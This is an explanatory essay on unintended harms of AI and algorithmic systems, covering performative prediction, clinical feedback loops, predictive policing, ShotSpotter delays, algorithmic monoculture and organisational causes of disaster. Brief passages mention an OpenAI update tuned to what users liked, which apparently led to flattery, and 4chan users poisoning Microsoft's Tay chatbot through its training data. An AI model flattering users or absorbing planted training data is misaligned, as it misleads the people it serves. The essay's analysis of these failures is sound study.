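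The commitment to showing a range of people was reasonable for most requests, but Google mistakenly applied it even where it conflicted with accuracy or with what the user had plainly asked for. The two kinds of exception that Raghavan listed are not obscure, and a tester with a hundred prompts about historical figures would almost certainly have noticed the problem within an hour.

Raghavan's account does not establish that the value stopped anyone at Google from asking questions, although critics said at the time that it had. The account gives a commercial reason for diversity alongside the principled one, and it is consistent with an ordinary error in which nobody thought to test historical prompts during a hurried launch. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, called the results "completely unacceptable" in a note to staff that NPR reviewed, and promised better launch procedures and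 more adversarial testing, as Michigan Public (2024) reported. These remedies suit an ordinary error. If internal messages showed that staff had noticed the odd pictures and felt unable to object, the case that a basic value stopped inquiry would be much stronger, and more testing would not be enough.

Merton's argument that acting on a value can undermine that value applies here. Google wanted a feature that would work for people of every background, but for a while after the suspension it would not draw people at all. The irony is harsher in the Dutch case, where an effort to protect a benefits system from abuse did the most damage to the people who depended on it most.

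### Does wanting a result make people careful?

Merton argued that strong feeling leads people to skip studying what could go wrong, or to study it one-sidedly. This was his reply to the sensible objection that an organisation that badly wants something to succeed ought to study the risks closely.

Both technology companies studied their changes before launch. Facebook surveyed tens of thousands of people and, according to a spokeswoman, ran three tests on users. OpenAI ran evaluations, safety checks, expert trials and an A/B test. Yet much of this work tested whether the change would produce the result the company wanted. Facebook's analysts used past experiments to predict how many posts people would write, and OpenAI's A/B test measured whether users liked the model. Merton predicted this kind of one-sided study, but it did not require anyone to be emotional. Once a team has chosen a measure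 of success, careful and honest analysts can spend all their time on it.

The objection is right about harms that threaten the interest itself, because the organisation has good reason to find and fix them. OpenAI wanted people to like ChatGPT, and it learned within days from its own monitoring, including user feedback, that the update was going badly. But wanting a result gives an organisation very little protection against harms that come with achieving it. Facebook wanted interaction, and angry posts produced plenty of it, so part of the harm counted as success in the company's main measure. Nearly two years after the first internal warnings, Zuckerberg was still unwilling to accept a material loss of interaction to reduce that harm.

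All of these cases went wrong, and leaked documents and official inquiries seldom exist for launches that went well. Plenty of organisations may have wanted something just as badly, tested it thoroughly and avoided harm. We can learn from these cases how interest narrows an inquiry, but not how often it does.

Where an urgent interest drives a deployment, designers can measure something that the wanted result might damage, and decide before launch how bad that second figure must be for them to stop. Facebook could have asked survey respondents how the comments under a post made them feel. A second measure helps less where a value is at work, because people who feel bound to act may not regard bad results as a reason to stop. The Dutch tax authority kept going despite complaints, court cases and advice from officials. It lacked permission to make exceptions, which the Council of State had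 recommended in 2004, before anyone had a particular suspect in mind. People can agree on exceptions for extreme cases more easily at that stage than after a scandal, when anyone who asks for leniency can seem to be siding with the fraudsters.

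## Predictions that change what they predict

A system that learns from the results of its own decisions, as the Dutch tax authority's risk models did, can mislead its users even when they are careful and honest.

Merton's 1936 paper discussed self-defeating predictions, such as Marx's. The best-known example in his 1948 essay on self-fulfilling predictions is a bank run. A sound bank cannot repay all its depositors at once, because it has lent out much of their money. If a rumour that the bank is failing leads them all to try to withdraw their money, it fails.

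Merton defined a self-fulfilling prophecy as one that is initially false. An AI system's prediction may instead be accurate under existing practice, then lead to a change in practice that alters the outcome. Many such predictions are also meant to help prevent the outcome they predict. When a hospital predicts a patient's collapse and prevents it, its records look much like those of a hospital with a bad model, because the predicted collapse never happened.

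### A mathematical version

Machine learning usually assumes that a model will be used on the same kind of data it was trained on. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues dropped this assumption in *Performative Prediction* (2020) and let the data depend on which model is in use. A model's performative risk is its average error on the data that result once people act on its predictions. The model is performatively stable if retraining on those data would produce the same model, and performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk.

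A stable model need not be optimal, as their example of a biased coin shows. The same mathematics can describe a bank. Suppose it lends to two groups of equal size, and that 70% of one and 30% of the other would default if everyone paid the same interest. The bank charges people more if it thinks them risky, which makes them more likely to default. For each point by which a group's predicted risk differs from 50%, its real default rate moves another 0.2 points in the same direction. A model trained on the old records predicts 70% for the riskier group, and once the bank acts on this, the real rate is:

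50 + 20 + 0.2 × (70 − 50) = 74%

Retraining raises the prediction to 74%, which raises the actual rate to 74.8%, and both settle at 75% after further rounds. The predictions now match the outcomes, and no one could tell from the current records that the bank's own interest rates account for five of those points.

The optimal model would predict an 83.3% default rate for this group, although only 76.7% would then default. Its average squared error is still slightly lower than the stable model's (0.183 against 0.188), because exaggerated predictions push the two groups' default rates further apart, which makes defaults easier to predict. A bank that considered only error would therefore choose the model that does more harm to the riskier group.

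Retraining settles down here because each change in the prediction moves the real rate by only a fifth as much. The general condition that Perdomo and colleagues proved involves three quantities:

- sensitivity: how far the data can shift when the model changes by a given amount
- smoothness: a limit on how quickly the slope of the error changes as the model or the data change (a lower number means a smoother error)
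- strong convexity: how sharply the error curves upwards around the best model

Repeated retraining is certain to converge on a single stable model if sensitivity, which measures how strongly people react to a new model, is less than strong convexity divided by smoothness. This means their reaction must be weak compared with how clearly the data determine the best model. If they react more strongly, retraining may never converge.

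An imaginary hospital ward illustrates one of the paper's counterexamples. Staff treat patients whenever the predicted risk is at least 50%, treatment always works, and untreated patients always deteriorate. If the model predicts a 100% risk for every patient, staff treat everyone and nobody deteriorates, so the retrained model predicts 0%. Staff then treat nobody, everyone deteriorates, and the next model predicts 100% again.

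Later work has relaxed the condition. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that some algorithms reach a form of stability however people react. These algorithms update the model continually, and their average error approaches that of the best fixed model in hindsight. On the imaginary ward, such an algorithm could keep moving between just above 50% and just below it. About half the patients would still go untreated, so a stable model does not necessarily help anyone. Frequent updates can also be impractical, because deploying a new model often costs far more than collecting data. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) tries to reduce the number of deployments needed.

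### An alert that works

A more realistic ward has 1,000 patients, of whom 100 would deteriorate if nobody acted. An alert flags 160 patients, including 80 of those 100, and staff prevent 60 of the 80 from deteriorating. The other 20 deteriorate anyway, as do the 20 whom the alert missed.

| | If nobody acted on the alert | When staff act on it |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients who deteriorate | 80 of 160 | 20 of 160 |
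| Other patients who deteriorate | 20 of 840 | 20 of 840 |
| Precision (share of flagged patients who deteriorate) | 50% | 12.5% |
| Sensitivity (share of deteriorating patients whom the alert flagged) | 80% | 50% |

Deteriorations have fallen from 100 to 40, but the alert's measured precision and sensitivity have become much worse. An auditor who saw only those two figures might recommend switching the alert off.

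Lenert, Matheny and Walsh (2019) argued in *Prognostic models will be victims of their own success, unless…* that this is a general problem. The better a model and the resulting treatment work, the faster the model will appear to degrade. Hospitals commonly retrain a model when its accuracy falls, but Lenert and colleagues warned that retraining may not always be the most effective response.

On this ward it could be dangerous. The records do not show the 60 deteriorations that staff prevented, so a retrained model would estimate a 12.5% risk for patients like those flagged. If the hospital issues alerts only above 30%, alerts for these patients would stop, and staff would lose the chance to prevent another 60 deteriorations in the next group of 1,000 patients. Retraining on that group's records would restore the 50% estimate and the alerts, much as in the alternating example.

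A hospital that always flags the 160 patients with the highest scores is safer, since 12.5% is still far above the 2.4% risk among the other patients. But retraining can also change the order within the flagged group. Suppose it contains two kinds of patient:

- 80 with an infection that is easy to treat. Untreated, 60 would deteriorate. Staff save 55, so the records show 5 deteriorations (6%).
- 80 with a heart condition that is hard to treat. Untreated, 20 would deteriorate. Staff save 5, so the records show 15 deteriorations (19%).

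The retrained model ranks the heart patients first. If a staff shortage later limits the ward to 80 alerts, staff will save 5 people instead of 55.

Recording who received treatment helps, because a model can then try to estimate each patient's risk without treatment. But the estimate requires similar patients who went untreated, and a ward that treats every flagged patient has none. A silent run before launch, like the one Mass General Brigham gave Epic's sepsis model, can provide data on such patients. Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, suggest also measuring how consistently clinicians follow a model's recommendations. If clinicians nearly always follow them, a fall in accuracy may be a sign that the model is working.

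### Harmful models that look accurate

The opposite mistake is to keep a model because it still looks accurate. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical hospital that wants to give radiotherapy to fewer patients with terminal cancer because of the side effects. The hospital predicts six-month survival from how fast each tumour grows, and treats only the patients with the best prospects, whose tumours grow slowly. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withdraws radiotherapy from the patients who were benefiting from it.

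Invented figures for 200 patients show what happens to the model's AUROC, the measure of how well it ranks patients:

| | Everyone treated | Only slow-growing tumours treated |
|---|---|---|
| Survivors among 100 patients with slow-growing tumours | 60 | 60 |
| Survivors among 100 patients with fast-growing tumours | 40 | 20 |
| AUROC | 0.60 | 0.71 |

Twenty more people die within six months. The model's accuracy improves because it predicted that patients with fast-growing tumours would do worse than other patients, and leaving them untreated widens the gap between the two groups.

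Rising accuracy can be a good or bad sign, depending on which patients the hospital treated before it adopted the model. Van Amsterdam and colleagues worked this out for a simple case in which the model uses one yes-or-no characteristic, the mix of patients stays the same, and the hospital previously treated either everyone or no one.

| Before the model | With the model | If accuracy rises | If accuracy falls |
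|---|---|---|---|
| Treated everyone | Treats only low-risk patients | Harm | Benefit |
| Treated everyone | Treats only high-risk patients | Benefit | Harm |
| Treated no one | Treats only low-risk patients | Benefit | Harm |
| Treated no one | Treats only high-risk patients | Harm | Benefit |

The radiotherapy example belongs in the first row and the ward alert in the last. Few hospitals are as simple as the cases in the table, so it is more useful as a warning against relying on accuracy than as a way to diagnose a particular model.

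The same paper proves that if a model's predicted risks match the observed ones both before and after launch, either nobody's treatment changed or the changes made no difference to the outcome. The paper calls such a model useless for treatment decisions, which goes a little too far. A hospital might use one to stop giving an unpleasant treatment to patients who don't benefit from it. Their survival would stay the same, but they would avoid the side effects.

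Retraining can make a harmful prediction harder to correct. Balcarcel and colleagues give the example of ECMO, a treatment in which a machine adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. A hospital reserves it for patients with at least a 10% chance of survival. A model estimates a 9% chance for a patient with severe lung failure and a past stem-cell transplant, so the patient does not receive ECMO and dies. After several years of such decisions, the retrained model estimates a 0% chance for similar patients. If ECMO has improved in the meantime, the hospital won't find out.

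The hospital also can't learn from these deaths whether the original prediction was right. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* includes cases in which acting on a prediction changes only how the predicted outcome comes about. If a patient who would have died even with ECMO dies without it, the record looks the same as that of a patient ECMO would have saved.

### Where police look for crime

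Police records have a similar gap, because officers discover crimes only in the places they visit. PredPol, which Los Angeles and other American cities have used, uses the type, place and time of recorded crimes to predict where crime will occur. In *To predict and serve?*, Lum and Isaac (2016) tested PredPol's published algorithm on drug crime in Oakland, California.

The study first used real arrest records. Two areas with largely non-white, low-income populations had about 200 times as many drug arrests as the rest of the city, but estimates based on a national health survey suggested that drug use was much more evenly spread. Using the police records, the algorithm would have targeted Black people at roughly twice the rate of white people, although the two groups' estimated drug use was about the same. This disparity does not depend on a feedback loop, because the algorithm reproduces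 a pattern already in the records.

Lum and Isaac found the feedback loop in a simulation, which assumed that police would record 20% more crime wherever the algorithm sent them. As those crimes were added to its data, the algorithm predicted with steadily increasing confidence that crime was concentrated in the places it had already picked. The simulation shows what happens if extra patrols find extra crime, but they did not observe any patrols that the software had directed.

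Critics questioned the drug use estimates, but HRDAG's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* argues that the loop would arise even if those estimates were wrong, because targeted patrols skew even records that start out representative. PredPol objected that it does not predict drug crimes because police can enforce drug laws selectively, according to Mic's *(Exclusive) Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows*.

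In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) analysed a model with one officer and two areas. Each day the officer visits one area, with odds that depend on how much crime is recorded in each, and any crime the officer finds goes into the records. If both areas have the same crime rate, the starting records and early luck determine how visits are split in the long run. If each area starts with one recorded crime, every split is equally likely. If a visit turns up a crime 10% of the time in one area and 11% in the other, the officer eventually goes only to the second.

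"Eventually" can be a very long time. If each area again starts with one crime and luck plays no part, the second area would have to record about 31 billion crimes (9¹¹) before it received nine visits for every one to the first. Over any realistic period, early luck would matter much more than the one-point difference in crime rates.

Residents also report crimes, whether or not an officer is nearby. If they do so in proportion to the true crime rates, the area with the 10% rate should get 47.6% of the visits (10 ÷ 21). Ensign and colleagues' formula gives its actual long-run share:

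| Weight given to crimes that police discover | Share of visits to the 10% area |
|---|---|
| 0% | 47.6% |
| 50% | 46.4% |
| 90% | 37.6% |
| 99% | 9.0% |
| 100% | 0% |

The loop should therefore be mild for crimes that victims usually report, such as car theft, and severe for crimes that police have to look for, such as drug possession. This supports PredPol's choice to leave out drug crimes. But leaving them out does not help where residents distrust the police and report less, because the reported crimes are then skewed as well. Ensign and colleagues also showed that adjusting the data before they reach the software can remove the loop in their model, in effect giving a discovered crime less weight where police patrol more.

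"Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing" says that these loops had been "empirically shown", but the work it cites is Lum and Isaac's simulation. To demonstrate a loop in the field, researchers would have to follow a deployed system's patrols and records over time and compare them with a measure of crime that does not depend on where police go.

### Gaming the score

People may also change their behaviour on purpose once they know how a system scores them. Suppose 50 of 100 loan applicants would repay, and a bank approves anyone with few open credit lines. It approves 40 people who would repay and 10 who would not, so 80% of the loans are good. If another 20 who would not repay close some accounts to qualify, only 40 of the 70 loans (57%) are good. The bank may then tighten its rule and reject people who would have repaid.

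Perdomo and colleagues simulated this kind of response using real credit data. Their applicants could alter some characteristics, such as the number of credit lines, but not others, such as age, and the alterations had no effect on whether they repaid. The behaviour counts as gaming because of that last assumption. Someone who pays off debts to get a better score may become a safer borrower, which a bank should welcome. The researchers also proved that retraining can cope with gaming, provided, as before, that applicants do not respond too strongly to changes in the model.

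The evidence that people game AI systems comes from outside lending. Publishers and political parties adapted their posts to earn the points Facebook gave for interaction. In 2016, users of the message board 4chan flooded Microsoft's chatbot Tay with offensive messages, which became part of its training data. Within a day, Tay was producing similar messages and its Twitter account was on hold. The Facebook case is closer to the bank's problem because the publishers wanted a better score, whereas Tay's users wanted to spoil the system.

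### What happens in real deployments

It is hard to tell how common these effects are, because a model can lose accuracy for many reasons. *Moving beyond the benchmarks*, published in 2026, describes a study that followed four machine learning models across 1.83 million records for two and a half years. Their performance declined gradually, but the study attributed this to changes in the patients, which could have happened even if nobody had used the models. The article also cites evidence that acting on predictions can reduce accuracy, but that evidence came from a simulation based on 130,000 intensive care admissions.

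*Temporal maintenance of an adolescent suicide attempt screening score in national surveys*, also from 2026, found that neither steady decline nor lasting stability in performance is a safe assumption. Updating a model with too few recent cases can make its performance worse. A hospital therefore cannot infer from falling accuracy that its treatments are working, or from stable accuracy that its model has had no effect.

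Feedback may have affected a deployed system, Google Flu Trends, which estimated flu outbreaks from people's searches. It consistently overestimated flu cases from 2011 to 2014. Lum and Isaac report that many people blame changes to Google's search engine, which had begun suggesting flu-related searches to people who did not have flu. If so, Google distorted its own data through its search suggestions rather than its flu forecasts.

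Balcarcel and colleagues point out that TRIPOD+AI, a reporting guideline for prediction models, does not require researchers to say how predictions and the treatments that followed might have affected a model's performance. Their examples, including the ECMO patients, are illustrations rather than measured cases. They recommend trials that randomly assign whole hospitals, units or teams to work with or without a model, but acknowledge that these trials are expensive and can take so long that the model is out of date by the end.

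From 2012 to 2023, Wisconsin gave schools dropout risk scores for pupils in grades 6 to 9, based on more than 40 characteristics. According to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), the state did not tell schools how to act on the scores, and nobody systematically recorded what they did. In *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (2023), Perdomo and colleagues found that the scores ranked pupils accurately by risk. The system may have raised graduation rates slightly, but the researchers could not rule out that it had no effect.

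*Unpacking the "Black Box" of AI in Education* (2023) cites experimental evidence that early warning systems in schools can reduce chronic absence and course failure. If Wisconsin's schools had used the scores to keep many high-risk pupils from dropping out, the scores would probably have looked less accurate. Their accuracy could mean that teachers mostly ignored them, or that teachers tried hard to help and failed. The state would need to know which happened before deciding whether to improve the scores, the help pupils received, or both.

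## Harms from many systems and people interacting

Merton mostly studied the consequences of actions by a single person or organisation. Harm can also come from a composition effect, in which many individually reasonable actions produce a collective result that no single actor chose. His categories fit such cases awkwardly, because everyone involved may fully understand their own action.

### Boudon and Perrow

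Raymond Boudon developed the idea in the 1970s, partly through his work on education. A pupil who stays at school longer than others has a better chance of a good job. If all pupils stay longer and the number of good jobs does not grow, employers ask for higher qualifications, and everyone studies for more years to compete for the same jobs. No pupil has made a mistake, since anyone who left early would do even worse.

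The sociologist Charles Perrow studied accidents in industrial plants and other organisations. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), he argued that some systems will eventually have serious accidents however well people run them, because they combine two features. "Complex interaction" means the parts affect one another in ways the designers did not plan and the operators cannot easily see. "Tight coupling" means events follow one another so quickly, and with so little slack, that nobody can step in.

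A university has complex interactions but loose coupling, so a problem in one department rarely stops the others from working. A nuclear power station has complex interactions and tight coupling. At Three Mile Island in 1979, a valve stuck open, but a light in the control room showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. Operators thought it was shut and cut the flow of emergency cooling water. San Francisco's stalled robotaxis also fit Perrow's description fairly well, since traffic lights, cars and remote staff affected one another within a few hours.

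Boudon's idea explains how harm can occur even when nobody is ignorant or makes a mistake. Perrow argues that safeguards can also cause accidents, because each one adds a part that can interact with the others.

Both ideas can explain too much. Almost any social outcome results from what many people did, and a theorist who knows the outcome can usually think of good reasons for each person's behaviour. The sociologist Andrew Hopkins objected that Perrow gave no clear way to measure complexity or coupling, which makes it tempting to classify a system only after its accident. He also thought better management could have prevented the accident at Three Mile Island. Eighteen months earlier, a valve at an Ohio plant had stuck open as one later did at Three Mile Island, and the operators had made a similar mistake. Kroll and colleagues accept that accidents can happen when every component works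 as intended, but they deny that disasters are usually unforeseeable.

An explanation of this kind is testable when it identifies the shared resource and predicts who will lose as demand grows. A study of policing in Chicago did both.

### Gunshot alerts and emergency calls

ShotSpotter detects and locates gunfire using machine learning and microphones on buildings and streetlights. A human reviewer checks each detection before the company alerts the police. Chicago introduced the system in 12 of its 22 police districts between January 2017 and May 2018. It led to about 70 dispatches a day, and officers spent about 20 minutes at each scene. Three or more officers usually attended, so the dispatches took up roughly 75 hours of police time a day.

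*The Unintended Consequences of Policing Technology* (Topper and Ferrazares, 2026) found that this slowed the response to 911 calls unrelated to gunfire. Dispatchers took 22% longer to send an officer, and officers arrived 13% later. These delays were about one minute and two minutes respectively, according to a 2024 draft of the study. The probability of an arrest fell by 9%, from a base of only about 3% of calls.

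The researchers used a staggered difference-in-differences design, which relied on districts getting ShotSpotter at different times. They compared the change in response times after a district's system went live with the change over the same period in districts without it. This isolates ShotSpotter's effect only if response times in both groups would otherwise have followed similar trends. They saw little sign of diverging trends in the year before activation.

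The researchers also tested whether a shortage of officers caused the delays. On days when a district had fewer officers than usual, ShotSpotter lengthened dispatch times by 27%, compared with 14% on better-staffed days. Each additional alert in a district added about six seconds to that day's average dispatch time and eight seconds to the average arrival time.

A covered district had about six alerts a day, which would account for 36 seconds of the one-minute delay in dispatch and 48 seconds of the two-minute delay in arrival. If these estimates are right, the alerts explain only about half of the effect, and something else may also have slowed the police in those districts. Chicago was opening police technology centres there at around the same time, although the results held up when the researchers allowed for this. The arrival finding is also less certain than the dispatch finding because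 45% of arrival times were missing.

The size of the delay is surprising at first. VerBruggen (2025), in *Thinking Through the ShotSpotter Debate*, calculated that the alerts took up only about 12 minutes per officer per month. But a small amount of extra work can cause long delays when people are already busy. Suppose one patrol car answers calls that arrive at random. In a standard queueing model, the average wait is the average length of a call multiplied by u ÷ (1 − u), where u is the share of time the car is busy. Six alerts on top of a typical district's 73 top-priority calls add about 8% to the work:

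| Share of time busy before | Share after | Increase in average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 54% | 17% |
| 80% | 86.4% | 59% |

Real districts have many cars and shorter waits, but waits still rise steeply as the last free officers become busy.

In its *Response to Campaign Zero Claims* (2024), SoundThinking, the maker of ShotSpotter, had already rejected the general charge that the system slows 911 responses. The company argued that 80–90% of gunfire goes unreported, so its alerts reveal a real need for police, and that dispatchers rightly put gunfire ahead of less urgent calls. It also cited research in which officers responded faster to ShotSpotter alerts than to residents' reports of gunfire. Those findings are compatible with the Chicago study, because police can reach gunfire sooner and other calls later. The argument about urgency is harder to dismiss, but the delayed calls also included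 possible threats to life, and Chicago's inspector general found that only about 9% of alerts led to evidence of a gun crime.

The system may also have saved lives. The University of Chicago Crime Lab estimated, with about 75% confidence, that it saved around 85 lives a year. Topper and Ferrazares found no significant change in the number of gun victims, but that number does not measure how many survived. VerBruggen reports that in 2024, officers gave aid to gunshot victims after 160 alerts, and someone had also called 911 in all but eight of those cases.

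Chicago switched ShotSpotter off in September 2024. UChicago Justice Project's *Chicago After Shotspotter* reports that police then responded to the most urgent calls 4.2 minutes faster than before in areas that had used it, about twice the improvement elsewhere. SoundThinking's chief executive objected in *Evaluating Gunshot Detection Technology Impact Requires the Right Measures* that the analysis compared summer with winter, left out gunshot calls and used much safer neighbourhoods as its control. The analysis left out those calls because police data did not always separate alerts from residents' reports, according to WTTW News' *CPD Officers Responded Faster to 911 Calls on South, West Sides* (2026). The objection about the seasons is more serious, since the gap between the two sets of areas became large only in December. The analysis's author acknowledged that he had not meant to "establish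 definitive causation", according to Axios' *Chicago pols clash over shot detection report* (2026). His result is in the same direction as the earlier study's but adds little evidence.

### Conference papers and bug reports

STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, was overloaded with submissions without anyone having to install an AI system. Its two previous editions drew about 800 submissions, while the public list for 2027 showed 1,665 in November 2026. The programme committee wrote in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026) that AI had made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them.

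Feige (2026), in *A track system for handling submissions to competitive TCS conferences*, observes that work done almost entirely by AI, and comparable in quality to papers at major conferences, is becoming more frequent. More papers are not harmful in themselves, but somebody has to review them all. If each paper needs three reviews and each reviewer can write ten, 800 papers require 240 reviewers and 1,665 require about 500. An author who submits one more paper adds only three reviews to a total of nearly 5,000, and so has little reason to hold back.

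STOC's experimental rules limit each author to five submissions, make submissions public under their authors' names, and require a video in which an author explains the work. These rules discourage authors from submitting papers they don't understand. Both authors and reviewers may still use AI, and STOC had offered authors AI feedback on their papers for the 2026 edition. Feige thinks AI can make reviewing faster and better too, so the capacity to judge papers may also grow.

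A limit of five papers per author restrains prolific authors but does nothing about large numbers of people who each submit one or two. For 2027, ICLR, a machine learning conference, allows 20 papers per author but only one from anyone who has never published at a major conference in the field. This addresses a rush of newcomers more directly, but it also holds back a newcomer with two good papers.

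Volunteers who maintain open-source software have had a similar problem with AI-written bug reports. Daniel Stenberg leads the development of curl, a free and widely used program for transferring data. In *Death by a thousand slops* (2025), he wrote that about 20% of that year's security reports were AI-generated junk, and that only about 5% of all reports described real vulnerabilities. Each report occupied three or four people for at least half an hour. At the low end, the team spent about 30 person-hours on reports for every real vulnerability (20 reports × 3 people × half an hour).

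The curl project paid rewards for real vulnerabilities, so someone could spend a few minutes generating a report with AI in the hope of being paid. The project stopped offering rewards in early 2026. Yet Daniel Stenberg, its lead developer, praised a researcher who had used AI tools to find dozens of genuine bugs in curl. Careless senders, unlike this researcher, leave all the checking to the maintainers.

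### Many employers, one model

Suppose ten employers each wrongly reject a qualified applicant 20% of the time. The chance that all ten reject the same applicant depends on how many models they use:

- ten models with independent errors: 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million
- two such models, each used by five employers: 4%
- one model: 20%

Every employer has the same error rate in all three situations, so none could detect the difference from its own records. When many decision-makers use the same or similar models, researchers call it "algorithmic monoculture". *Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023) points out that this arises partly because few organisations can afford to build their own systems. It also cites the argument that shutting the same people out everywhere is unfair to them even if the model is accurate overall.

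Employers can also end up worse off. Kleinberg and Raghavan's *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) models firms that take turns, in random order, hiring their favourite remaining candidate. Each firm chooses between its own ranking and a more accurate one that a vendor sells to everybody. The paper shows that the firms' hires can get worse overall when they all choose the vendor's ranking.

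In a small example, two firms hire from three candidates worth 10, 2 and 0. Each ranking of the candidates is either correct or exactly reversed. A firm's own ranking is correct 80% of the time, and the vendor's 88%. The table gives the average value of a firm's hire.

| | Other firm uses its own ranking | Other firm uses the vendor's |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own ranking | 5.48 | 5.21 |
| Firm uses the vendor's | 6.01 | 5.40 |

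Each firm does better with the vendor's ranking whatever the other firm does, so both buy it, and each ends up with 5.40 instead of 5.48. When the shared ranking is reversed, the firms hire the two worst candidates and miss the best one, whereas two separate rankings seldom fail together. Greater accuracy can outweigh this loss. If the vendor's ranking were correct 90% of the time, both firms would gain by sharing it.

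*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) questions how much applicants lose when employers share a model. If the number of jobs is fixed, a shared model leaves about as many people unemployed as separate models would, though probably different people. Rejection by one firm also does not always mean rejection by all, because a firm whose favourites have gone elsewhere will consider its next choices. This is a good reply to the ten-employer example if the firms are competing to fill a fixed number of posts. It works less well where decision-makers reject everyone below a fixed score, as a lender might. The paper also notes that one algorithm is far more likely to be biased against a particular group than 90 separate algorithms are to all be biased against it.

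*Picking on the Same Person* (2022) found that training different systems on the same data reliably made them fail the same people more often. Sharing a foundation model, a large general model that developers adapt to particular tasks, had mixed effects, which depended heavily on how developers adapted it. Buying systems from different vendors may not prevent shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) found that on one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time.

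Evidence from actual hiring is more limited. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) used data from pymetrics, which supplies screening models to many employers. Some employers shared an identical model, but this had little effect in the data because very few people applied to two employers that used the same one. The researchers therefore focused on people who applied for several positions screened by any pymetrics model. They compared how often all the employers rejected the same applicant with how often they would all have rejected if each had screened a different applicant drawn at random.

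That comparison can mislead because some applicants are weaker than others. Suppose half of all applicants are strong and face a 20% chance of rejection at each of three employers, while the rest are weak and face an 80% chance. Even if the employers decide independently, 26% of applicants will get three rejections, against 12.5% in the random comparison. A high rate of universal rejection therefore does not prove that a shared model is making mistakes.

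### Who could have foreseen the harm

By Merton's standard, a tool's designer has a better excuse for ignorance than whoever manages the resource its users share. SoundThinking could estimate how many alerts its sensors would produce, but Chicago knew how many officers it had and how busy they were. Once the first districts had the system, the city could have estimated the extra work by multiplying the number of alerts by the officers and minutes each one required. The delays, which took several months to become clear, would have been harder to predict.

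Other cities measured the effects on a smaller scale. The Wilson Center for Science and Justice's *Evaluation of Durham's ShotSpotter Installation* found that gunfire notifications more than doubled in the pilot area in Durham, North Carolina. The city gave the alerts second priority, and VerBruggen reports that they increased second-priority calls citywide by only about 2%. The evaluators suggested a still lower priority for alerts of one or two shots that nobody had reported to 911.

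Chicago gave every ShotSpotter alert top priority, so it could have reduced the delays without giving up the system by lowering the priority of some alerts. It could also have employed more officers. In an interview quoted in *Does ShotSpotter slow down response to 911 calls?* (Miller, 2024), Topper said that diverting police to the alerts could be acceptable if a department had enough officers.

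STOC's committee evidently expected trouble, since it wrote its rules before the papers came in, but it still received 1,665 papers. An individual author could have guessed that others would also use AI, but submitting less would not have noticeably reduced the total.

In hiring, an employer sees only its own decisions, and an applicant sees a series of rejections without knowing what caused them. A vendor can see whether its models reject the same people at many companies, as the pymetrics data show, but has little commercial reason to look. A regulator or researcher would have to combine records from competing companies to find people whom several vendors' models reject.

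## Harms that someone did foresee

In several of the earlier cases, somebody inside the organisation had foreseen the harm or at least felt uneasy, as Facebook's researchers and OpenAI's testers did. Kroll and colleagues argue that this is typical of disasters. They say people knew about the hazards before Chernobyl and the Challenger explosion, but social, political and economic pressures kept their organisations from acting, and that AI developers are now repeating the pattern. If they are right, many supposedly unforeseen harms belong in the cell of de Zwart's table for results that people foresaw and allowed.

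### Six organisational causes

Kroll and colleagues draw six causes from research on past disasters and look for each of them in AI:

- Poor risk perception: organisations underestimate a danger because information about it is scattered, or because they trust the design too much. In the 1980s a radiotherapy machine, the Therac-25, killed and injured patients while operators and regulators discounted the incidents. AI developers may similarly treat a good benchmark score as proof of safety.
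- Incentives: growth, profit and deadlines outweigh safety, as they did at Boeing. In AI companies, targets reward releases, and safety reviewers lack the power to veto them.
- Permanent rush: the US Navy lost the submarine USS Scorpion after cutting safety-critical work from an overhaul to get it back into service sooner. Talk of an "AI race" encourages similar haste.
- No bad news: a stress test by Silicon Valley Bank's risk staff showed that rising interest rates would hurt its bond holdings. The bank changed the assumptions in its risk model. About two and a half years later, losses on bonds set off a run, and the bank collapsed. Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, testified that the company had ignored its own research on how Instagram affected teenage girls' mental health.
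- Safe components in an unsafe system: parts that each work correctly can interact badly. Chernobyl's operators insisted that they had followed procedure. AI companies add filters to a model and may assume that the whole product is therefore safe.
- Kicking the can: designers leave hard decisions to operators, who then take the blame. When an Uber test car killed a woman with a bicycle in 2018, prosecutors charged the safety driver, although the automated system had also failed to recognise her.

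Some of these examples support the general claim better than others. Silicon Valley Bank is a good example because the bank's own staff had found the weakness. Cases of safe components in an unsafe system give less support, since Kroll and colleagues attribute those failures to interactions that people had not foreseen. They also use the care-management algorithm as an example of poor risk perception, but its developers did not see what was wrong with their proxy. Cases where the operator was blamed are little evidence of who knew about the danger. The examples show that organisations can ignore known hazards in several ways, but not how often they do, partly because famous disasters attract the long inquiries that turn up old memos.

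### Normalization of deviance

The sociologist Diane Vaughan's 1996 study of the Challenger disaster helps explain how people can know about a hazard without treating it as one. The shuttle exploded in 1986 after a rubber O-ring seal failed in the cold. Some people at NASA and its contractors knew this could happen. Vaughan called the underlying process the "normalization of deviance", which Kroll and colleagues describe as accepting a degraded state as normal because it has had no immediate visible consequences.

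Each success makes the next exception easier to justify, even though a short run of successes proves little. If a fault destroys one flight in 25, there is still a 66% chance that ten flights in a row will survive (0.96¹⁰). Anyone who wants to stop the eleventh flight then has to argue against ten successes. A few engineers repeatedly warned against launching Challenger's rockets below the temperatures they were designed for, but pressures at NASA and the contractor kept those warnings from stopping the launch.

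People in this position have the facts, but habit has changed what the facts mean to them. They are neither ignorant, in Merton's sense, nor knowingly accepting a harm. Kroll and colleagues conclude that letting people object is not enough. Critics also need real influence over the decision, and the organisation has to agree beforehand which concerns will settle it.

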